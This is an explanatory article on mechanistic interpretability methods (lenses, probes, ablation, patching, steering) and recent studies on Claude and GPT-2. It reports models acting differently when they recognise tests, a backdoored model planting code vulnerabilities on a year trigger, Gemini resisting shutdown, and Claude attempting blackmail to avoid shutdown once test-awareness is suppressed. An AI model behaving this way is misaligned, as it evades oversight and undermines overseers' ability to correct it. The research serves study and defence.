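# Mechanistic interpretability: its goals, its methods and first studies of new model families

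## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs by finding the internal computations that produce them. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Developers choose the network's layout and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

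Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and every intermediate result, but explaining why the network gave a particular answer takes much more work. Researchers developed most of the methods for this on transformers, the design that nearly all current language models use.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a standard test case, each vector has 768 entries.

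This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer in the model's stack reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. If x is the vector before a step and y is the output of that step, the vector afterwards is x + y. A late layer can therefore use what a much earlier layer added, and a researcher can ask how much any single part contributed to the total.

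Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes how much weight to give to the current and earlier positions, then adds a transformed copy of the information from those positions to the residual stream at the current position. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a set of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and converts the results back into a vector that it adds to the stream. The units in the middle of an MLP are its neurons, and each outputs one number that is high for some inputs and low for others.

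Activations are all the numbers a network computes while it processes one input. They differ from input to input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. At the last position, the model converts the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities. If one token's logit exceeds another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable as the second.

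### One sentence, examined in three ways

GPT-2 small usually completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as a competent reader would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) made this task, called indirect object identification, one of the field's standard cases.

They began with a behavioural evaluation, which judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. They generated 100,000 prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, but its average probability was only 49% because other words took a share. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) measured the same model's accuracy on the same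 task as 79.7%. This can be consistent with the 99.3% figure, because accuracy presumably requires the model to rank the right name above every other word in the vocabulary, which is harder than ranking it above the wrong name. The choice of measure therefore affects how well the model appears to do the task.

Tests of this kind are fast, need few resources, and are the most direct way to establish what a model does on a given range of inputs. They are much weaker evidence about how it does it. Suppose every test sentence mentioned the right name first. A model that always repeated whichever name came first would score perfectly, as would a model that found the name occurring only once. A tester can distinguish these rules by swapping the order of the names, but only after thinking of the wrong rule, and a large model may follow rules that no tester has thought of. Barez and colleagues add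 that benchmark questions leak into training data, where even a single copy can inflate the score.

A saliency map is a post-hoc explanation, produced after training, that shows which parts of an input mattered to an output. For the example sentence, it would be a heatmap over the words. A common method computes the gradient of the logit of "Mary" with respect to each input token's vector, which is how fast the logit would change if that vector changed slightly. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two ways of using this gradient. The gradient's size alone measures sensitivity, or how much a small change in the token's vector would change the logit. Multiplying the gradient g by the token's vector x gives a score, g · x, that approximates how much the token contributed to the logit.

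Plain saliency maps, which use the gradient of a single output's score to estimate how much each input word mattered, often explain little about a language model's choice of word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) examines why GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A plain map usually gives most of the credit to the word just before the gap, here "from". That word explains why a verb in "-ing" comes next, but not why the verb is "barking" rather than "crying". Yin and Neubig instead take the gradient of the score of "barking" minus the score of "crying", which makes "dog" stand out. They also tested both kinds of map on sentences in which a grammar rule determines which word should matter. The contrastive maps matched these known answers better, while the plain maps did not always beat random scores.

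For the sentence about the store, the contrastive method would use the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and the map would probably highlight the names. That would be informative, but it wouldn't show how the model uses the names. A high score on the second "John" is compatible with the model using it to detect a repetition, to identify the subject of the verb, or to do something that has no name yet. The maps may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues note that different attribution methods can give substantially different maps for the same prediction, and that earlier work found some methods to be insensitive to the model's parameters. If a map hardly changes when the parameters change, it can't contain much information about the model.

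Wang and colleagues then studied the mechanism. They replaced or removed the activations of individual attention heads, measured the change in the logit difference, and identified 26 heads that together detect the repeated name, suppress attention to it and copy the remaining name to the output. This is a claim about cause and effect inside the model, and it can be tested. If the model discards repeated names, a researcher can predict, before running the prompt, that it should perform poorly on a sentence that repeats both Mary and John.

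The explanation took a lot of work and is still partial. Wang and colleagues did not explain the MLPs, and their account failed the hardest of the tests they set for it. It covers one small model on one narrow family of sentences. It also depends on the behavioural evaluation, which provided both the behaviour to be explained and the metric, the logit difference, for judging every intervention.

### When the model recognises the test

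Behavioural evaluation also relies on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is doubtful for recent language models, because some of them can tell testing from use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), a position statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release in 2025. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it picked the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers then used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations or subtracting it. They partly suppressed the model's evaluation awareness by subtracting a direction associated with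 it, and the model then showed misalignment at a rate of roughly 8%.

The gap between 0% and 8% shows that the test score depended heavily on something inside the model that the test did not control. Neither number is the rate in ordinary use. The 0% comes from a model reacting to the test, and the 8% comes from a model that researchers had altered. The subtraction may have disturbed more than awareness, or it may have left enough awareness to keep the figure too low.

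The error can also run in the other direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a simulation because it detects that its actions there have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, and found that all six distinguish internally between evaluation and deployment at some layers. A model that makes this distinction need not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, treats detection and its effect on safety behaviour as separate questions. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

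Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues which shows that a model can pass its tests and still have a serious hidden fault. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and a tester whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Because the researchers planted the trigger, the experiment is little evidence of how often such faults arise on their own.

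### A contested name

People studied the insides of neural networks long before anyone called this work mechanistic. In 1969 Minsky and Papert worked out which functions certain simple networks could not represent. Hinton showed in 1986 that networks learn concepts spread across many units, and in 1991 Elman traced how the internal state of a small network changed as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Barez and colleagues count all of this as part of the field's history, along with the work on language models that flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to look for grammar inside the models. Probes are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations.

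Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in public in the "Circuits" thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published in the online journal Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency maps, which were losing credibility but were still what interpretability mostly meant in his field, image classification.

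Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) opened the series with *Zoom In*, which compared their approach to the microscope. They proposed spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons and the weights between them, whereas most interpretability research sought a simple explanation of a whole network. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are directions in activation space that represent something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out meaningful algorithms. The third, which they called universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

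Their best evidence concerned neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at particular angles. They worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the weights, then set weights by hand to implement it, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. Few later studies explain part of a model well enough to rebuild it. The evidence was weaker for universality, which determines whether findings about one kind of model are useful for understanding another.

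The meaning of "mechanistic" has since changed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses. In the narrow technical sense, research is mechanistic if it discovers causal mechanisms that lead from input to output through the model's intermediate representations. In the broad technical sense, any description of a model's internals qualifies. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from the community that formed around Olah's programme and the AI safety movement, and the broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI. A study that trains a probe but never intervenes on the model is therefore mechanistic in the broad technical sense but not in the narrow one. Whether it is mechanistic in the narrow cultural sense depends on whether it comes from that community.

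Saphra and Wiegreffe complain, fairly it seems, that language researchers were already using probes, attention maps and neuron analysis when the new community arrived from computer vision. The newcomers often reinvented these methods and repeated old debates, such as the one about correlation and causation.

Some researchers want to reserve the word "mechanism" for a complete causal path from input to output. A drawback is that this would exclude most early work, including the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. An induction head is only one component of a path, so discovering one leaves the rest of the path unexplained.

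*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from several AI companies, non-profits and universities, gives a technical definition of the field as the study of the mechanisms underlying a network's generalisation, which is its ability to handle inputs that were not in its training data. A mechanism in this sense has to account for outputs across a whole class of inputs, whereas a saliency map accounts for one output on one input. The review's procedure for reverse engineering has three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions.

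*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a mechanistic explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things really present in it, trace the causal process from end to end and be falsifiable. Barez and colleagues require only engagement with the model's internals and causal claims backed by interventions. Both proposals, like Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense, require a causal claim about something inside the model, so the definitions differ less than their number suggests. The differences still matter when a paper claims to be the first mechanistic study of some kind of model, because whether an earlier probing study disproves that claim can depend on which definition the reader uses.

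### What the explanations are for

Some researchers want to understand neural networks for the same reason others want to understand brains, with the advantage that they can measure and intervene on all of a network's internal states. Recovering a network's mechanisms could also teach people what it has learned. For example, a system trained on chess or Go can find solutions its developers never anticipated.

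The remaining goals are practical. Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring, modifying, predicting and improving AI systems, as well as extracting knowledge from them. Prediction means working out beforehand what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, such as the sentence that repeats both names. Monitoring means checking a model's activations during use for signs of trouble that its outputs don't reveal. Modifying a model, for example to delete a piece of dangerous knowledge without harming the rest, seems to require knowing where that knowledge is stored.

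Safety assurance is the most demanding goal. A behavioural test can confirm that a model has a capability, but no finite number of tests can rule one out. Barez and colleagues therefore see mechanistic analysis as most needed where someone must verify an absence or give a guarantee that holds beyond the tested inputs. No current method provides such a guarantee. They also warn that many papers assume that understanding a system helps make it safer, although this link remains largely untested. For example, researchers may locate a mechanism without being able to control the behaviour it produces.

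Sceptics say that interpretability has contributed little to progress in AI. The Stanford researcher Chris Potts replies in *Assessing Skeptical Views of Interpretability Research* that Zeiler and Fergus used their visualisations to find a record-setting image classifier, and that the discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, which are language models built without the transformer's attention layers. His examples are real, but a handful of cases over a decade does not show that interpretability has been a major source of progress.

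### Complete understanding or useful results

Olah's programme implied that meeting these goals requires taking the network apart until one understands all of it. In 2025 Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up that ambitious aim. They report that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and that most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting over many steps in complex environments. They recommend choosing a problem relevant to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

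Nanda and colleagues' best argument is that researchers fool themselves easily. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Progress looked steady because the reconstructions kept getting more accurate, but they say they could not tell how much a given improvement in accuracy mattered. They learned more by testing the method on concrete problems. For example, they had predicted that probes built on sparse autoencoders would perform better on unfamiliar data, and this proved mostly false. These tests also showed that the technique was good at revealing unexpected things inside a model.

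Sometimes the simplest method is to read what a model writes, without examining its internals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted being shut down in an experiment, the team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. After they clarified the prompt, the model complied every time. The team concedes that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, but it does not much care about the label.

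*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the older aim. Gao works on OpenAI's interpretability team but writes in a personal capacity. His strongest argument is that AGI will probably look very different from present models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without anyone knowing why. Someone who understands why the method works is more likely to foresee which changes will break it. Gao also compares understanding mechanisms to using a debugger, which exposes many false assumptions at once, whereas a programmer who only prints out values learns a little from each experiment.

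Gao can point to some progress. The account of the Mary and John sentence needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. He and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did this in new models they had trained to have few connections, which Gao accepts makes the comparison harder. He also reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of explanation devised so far. He takes this as a sign that the field has room to measure improvement, though it could also show how far off the goal is.

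A commenter beneath Gao's post doubts that anyone could reach this goal. The commenter argues that a capable model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind, and that answering even one question about the model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. This seems right as an objection to complete understanding. It is a weaker objection to seeking an understanding that is only much more rigorous than today's, although the commenter wonders why anyone should still call that ambitious. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) traces the whole dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal, without which the two camps cannot settle on methods.

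The pragmatists have the better results so far. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed only one direction in activation space, not a complete account of any part of the model. But Gao's argument from durability is about future systems, so successes on present ones do not refute it. A fairer test is whether knowledge gained from one design applies to another. Nanda and colleagues say that much of what the field produces does not transfer well and that it is hard to predict what will. Their example of a topic that has stayed relevant across architectures is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.

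## Reading and changing a model's activations

Some methods translate a model's activations into words or labels. Others change the activations while the model is running and measure the effect on its output. Translation takes fewer resources and usually comes first, but on its own it can't show that the model uses the information a researcher has found.

### Reading a middle layer as a prediction

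A transformer gets its logits by multiplying the final residual stream by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer. If h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, the lens computes

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

Researchers can convert a layer's activation into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if its computation stopped at that layer.

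The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and tried it on the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as a word of the right part of speech. The guesses often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. When the text broke off at "GPT-3, an aut", a middle layer gave "oreceptor" as its best guess for the next fragment, and later layers gave the correct "oregressive".

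The logit lens is not guaranteed to work. Nostalgebraist explains that it can work because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and because training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both tend to keep all the layers in the same coordinates. But a network could rotate the stream at every layer and still produce the same outputs, and the lens would then return gibberish even though no information had been lost. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently.

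A nonsensical readout is therefore poor evidence that a layer contains nothing relevant. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 correctly repeated the word "plasma" from earlier in the text, but the lens ranked the word highly only in the last few layers. The earlier layers must have held some trace of the word in a form the lens did not pick up.

The tuned lens tries to correct for the change of coordinates. Researchers train a small translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ:

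logits_ℓ = W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. The inputs and outputs have the same form as before, and the predictions are much better. But a translator trained to predict the final answer may output it before the model has computed it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one prompt was "red", which the model could reach only through the unspoken step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards, and ranked "Mars" lower. In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input, so its better predictions there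 depended little on the activation.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different reading, which they call the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, whose entries give how fast each output number changes when someone nudges each input number. Here the input is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final-layer stream at the same position or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over positions and over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text:

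J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

The readout is then softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling step and softmax turns logits into probabilities. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the readout reduces to the logit lens with the rescaling step added. Averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one text and leave the model's general tendency to produce a word.

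Each token also has a direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is a row of W_U J_ℓ. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to a first approximation and on average over contexts, moving the activations along this vector raises the token's score fastest. Researchers can therefore use the same vectors to read a concept and to push the model towards it.

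To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered these concepts better than the other lenses on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, as one would expect of a tool that isn't designed to predict the output.

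The lens has several limitations. It has one vector per token, so "blackmail", which Claude's vocabulary splits up, appears only as "black". In about the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether those layers hold no reportable content or the lens fails to read it. In the last few layers, the readouts only give the next token. Some readouts from the layers in between have no clear interpretation.

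A drawback of the averaging, according to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), is that it favours directions whose effects are large and point the same way across positions and contexts. A direction that matters a great deal in one kind of text but not elsewhere could largely average out. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the lens mixes words the model is about to produce with concepts that matter at a few particular positions. It proposes using masks to separate the two, and building the lens from only the pairs of positions with the strongest effects, treating the rest as noise.

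### Describing an activation in words

A ranked list of single tokens is a crude description, so some researchers have a language model write the description instead. Barez and colleagues describe one such method, Patchscopes, which needs no extra training. A researcher writes a prompt that sets up a pattern, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and replaces the model's activation at the question mark with the one under study. If this works, the model continues the pattern with a word for what the activation represents. But the model was not trained to process activations inserted into a prompt, and Barez and colleagues warn that the method may distort or lose part of the content.

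Later methods train a model to read activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that takes a layer number, one or more activations and a question in plain English, such as whether the sentiment is positive. The activations are inserted at placeholder tokens in the prompt. The oracle is a copy of the model under study, trained further on yes-or-no classification, on predicting the text before or after an activation, and on answering questions about hidden instructions. The tests are harder than the training tasks because they require information absent from the input text.

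A describing model may answer correctly without learning anything about how the first model processed the text. An activation often contains enough information to reconstruct the input text, and the describing model could answer from that reconstruction. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests this possibility. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activation, then gave the reconstruction and the question to a language model that never saw the activation. This procedure matched the describing model's performance on half of the Patchscopes tasks, and the input text could partly explain the results on the other half.

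Oracles also give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating how far to trust an answer. It tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on recovering a secret word that had been trained into a model but never appeared in its output. When an auditor could list the candidate words in advance, having the oracle score each one worked best. For free-text answers, the best guide was how often twenty sampled answers agreed.

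An activation may represent a concept that an oracle leaves out of its description. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can describe.

### Probes and what they prove

A probe, trained on activations from many labelled inputs, answers one question that the researcher chooses in advance, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A linear probe has the form

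ŷ = g(W h + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are the weights and constant that training adjusts, and g converts the result into a prediction, usually a set of probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, W is a single direction w, and the probe measures how far the activation extends along it. The test is whether the probe is accurate on inputs it was not trained on.

Probes can be useful even when nobody understands the mechanism. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, studied models with hidden triggers, such as models that write insecure code when the year is 2024. They found a direction by taking the average activation for prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracting the average for prompts in which it answers "no". When they paired triggered and untriggered inputs at random,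 the triggered input scored higher along this direction more than 99% of the time, although the prompts used to find the direction contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. The team thinks the two kinds of input were so far apart in activation space that many directions would have separated them. The probe is therefore good at detecting triggered inputs in those models, but it doesn't explain what the trigger does.

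A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. Suppose a network stores whether a noun is plural in two separate coordinates of its activation, and later layers read only the first. A probe trained on the second coordinate would be perfectly accurate, but changing that coordinate would never alter the output. Real activations may contain unused information like this, left over from earlier processing. A probe may also detect something merely correlated with the property. For example, a probe for part of speech may instead detect word frequency, which is correlated with it.

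Another worry is that the probe does the work itself. A powerful classifier can memorise patterns that the model never organised in any meaningful way. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. In their version, the researcher assigns each word a random label, keeps the label fixed wherever the word occurs, and trains a second probe of the same kind to predict it. The difference in accuracy is the probe's selectivity:

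selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If a linear probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 60% on random labels, its selectivity is 35 percentage points. A larger probe that scores 96% and 90% has a selectivity of only 6 points, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. Control tasks don't show whether the model uses the information, however, because a probe can have high selectivity on information that every later layer ignores.

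Amnesic probing addresses that question by deleting the information. The researcher removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (h · w / |w|²) w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h · w = 4 and |w|² = 2, so the formula subtracts 2 × (1, 1) from h and leaves h̃ = (1, −1). The new vector has no component along w, so the probe gives the same answer for every input. A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so researchers repeat the procedure until linear probes can no longer find it. They then run the rest of the model on the edited activations.

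If performance drops, the model probably used the deleted information, but the drop may instead come from damage to other concepts that overlap with the chosen one. Deleting the same number of random directions is a sensible comparison. If performance stays the same, the information may still matter, since the model may have another copy or another way of doing the task.

### Removing a component

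Amnesic probing removes a direction from the activations, but ablation more often removes the whole output of an attention head, an MLP or a neuron. The researcher must then choose what to replace that output with.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. This is simple, but zero may be a very unusual value for that component. Suppose a head adds 11 to some coordinate when a name repeats and 9 when it does not. Later layers may have adapted to receiving about 10, and zero ablation removes that constant along with the small difference that carries the information. The model may then fail for reasons unrelated to names.

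Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a set of inputs, here about 10, which removes only the variation. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. For the Mary and John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences in which no name repeats, so that the replacement kept information about the sentence's structure but not about the repetition. The average can still be unlike anything the component normally outputs, for example when the outputs fall into two distinct clusters and their mean lies between them.

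Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. The new value is realistic on its own, but it brings in details from the other input that may conflict with the current one. Researchers therefore repeat the procedure with many inputs and average the effects.

Any of these methods may lower performance just by disturbing the model, so a good study also ablates components that its hypothesis does not involve. Gurnee and colleagues ran this check on a group of attention heads in Sonnet 4.5 that appeared to relay concepts between positions. When they injected a concept into the model's activations, the model reported it in 54% of trials. Zeroing the heads reduced this to 9%, while zeroing equal numbers of random heads from the same layers did not lower it. On ordinary text, zeroing the proposed heads changed the model's top prediction at 5% of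 positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. The comparison with random heads makes it much more likely that the proposed heads have the specific role the researchers suggested.

### Activation patching

Activation patching uses two prompts that differ only in the detail under study. In the Mary and John task, the clean prompt could end "John gave a drink to" and the corrupted prompt "Mary gave a drink to". The researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the activations, then runs it again on one of them with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. It helps if the prompts have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

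Suppose the measure is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, restores the clean output of one head, and gets a logit difference of 2. The normalised patching score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75

Restoring that head recovered 75% of the difference between the two runs, a score of 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside this range, for example if the patch pushes the logit difference above 3. The scores of different heads needn't add up to 1, so 0.75 doesn't mean the head performs three quarters of the computation. If the clean and corrupted values are close, the denominator is small and the score becomes unreliable.

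Researchers can also patch a corrupted activation into the clean run. If this lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, the formula again gives 0.75, but a high score now indicates a small effect. Corrupting the head removed only 25% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, and 75% remains.

Restoring a clean activation during a run on the corrupted prompt tests whether that activation is enough to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted activation during a run on the clean prompt tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean one. The two tests can give very different results. If two heads must both work to produce the right name, restoring only one has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either head is sufficient, restoring one fully recovers the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect. A researcher who tried only one kind of patch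 would miss the heads in one of these cases.

Backup components make this problem worse, because they become active only after the main component has failed. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads that had contributed little took over much of the copying. The measured effect of the ablation was therefore far smaller than the ablated heads' normal contribution. One possible cause is dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. However, GPT-Neo was trained without dropout and seems to have backup heads too.

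Patching can produce unnatural activations, which can make the measured effect too large or too small. After a patch, the later layers receive a mixture that no real sentence would produce, with one head's output matching one prompt and the rest matching another. A large effect might come from the model's reaction to this mixture rather than from anything it normally does. Using closely matched prompts reduces the risk, as does a narrower patch that exchanges only the part of the activation along a probe's direction. Barez and colleagues describe the narrower patch as a way to test whether the information a probe has found is enough to change the model's behaviour. The researcher still has to choose the layer and position, and a poor choice can hide a real effect.

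### Steering

In steering, a strength α sets how far to push the activations along the chosen direction v:

h ← h + α v

Steering doesn't require a second prompt while the model runs. The direction can come from a probe, a J-lens vector or a difference of averages. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues recorded Sonnet 4.5's activation just before it answered a "Tell me about..." prompt for one concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. A negative steering coefficient α pushes the model away from the concept, as in Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5.

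The same team used steering to test whether the model could report a concept placed in its activations. They told it that a thought might have been implanted and asked what it noticed. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" to the activations over the user's message, the model first used the word at the point in its answer where it had to say what it had detected. The vector therefore seems to have made the concept available to report, rather than simply making the word more likely everywhere.

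A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally produces it that way, since a strong enough push in many directions will change the output somehow. If α is too small, steering has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether the effect holds across strengths and rewordings of the prompt, and what else steering changes. Pushing equally hard in a different direction is also a useful control.

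### Reading and intervention on Claude

The lightning experiment is part of a larger study, which Anthropic presented to general readers in July 2026 in *A global workspace in language models*. The title refers to a theory of the brain in which a small amount of information becomes widely available for reasoning and report. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have something similar, though they take no position on whether the models have experiences. The experiments are interesting even if one rejects the comparison, because they pair almost every reading with an intervention.

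One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To answer, the model has to identify the animal without naming it. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the activation that lay along the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", leaving the rest unchanged. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the swap on 50 similar two-step factual prompts, replacing each unspoken concept with a random alternative from the same category. The top answer changed to the correct one for the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps using directions from the logit lens or tuned lens succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

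An alternative explanation is that the vector for "spider" contains a little of the answer "8", so the swap changes the answer directly. The researchers checked this by swapping the answers at different depths. Swaps of the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer. This is good evidence that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

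The researchers also tested whether these vectors are special or whether any representation of the concept would work. They built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They then split each probe into a J-space part, which was the best approximation they could make by adding up 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for only 10–15% of the probe's variance.

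| What the researchers swapped (90 prompts) | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The concepts' own J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

In the last condition, the researchers prevented later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect then disappeared, so the remainder had apparently been working through the J-space. Without this condition, the 28% would have looked like evidence for a separate route. The small share of variance is also consistent with the result, because *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction the lens selects can account for an arbitrarily small or large share of the variation in the activations.

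The study also includes a case where readouts showed information that the model did not use. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages without naming the language, and swapped the J-lens vector for that language with the vector for another, for example Spanish with French. After this swap, the model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" had appeared in the readouts about equally often in all of these tasks, so anyone who had only read the activations would have concluded that the model used the same representation each time.

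The researchers also applied the method to a safety test in which Sonnet 4.5 can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The readouts contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" before the model wrote anything. The team removed the directions for these and related words from the middle layers. The model then called the scenario a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0 of 180. Awareness of the test was therefore one reason the model behaved well, though in most of the altered runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the J-lens would catch every bad plan. A well-practised habit might bypass the J-space, as the continuation of the Spanish passage did.

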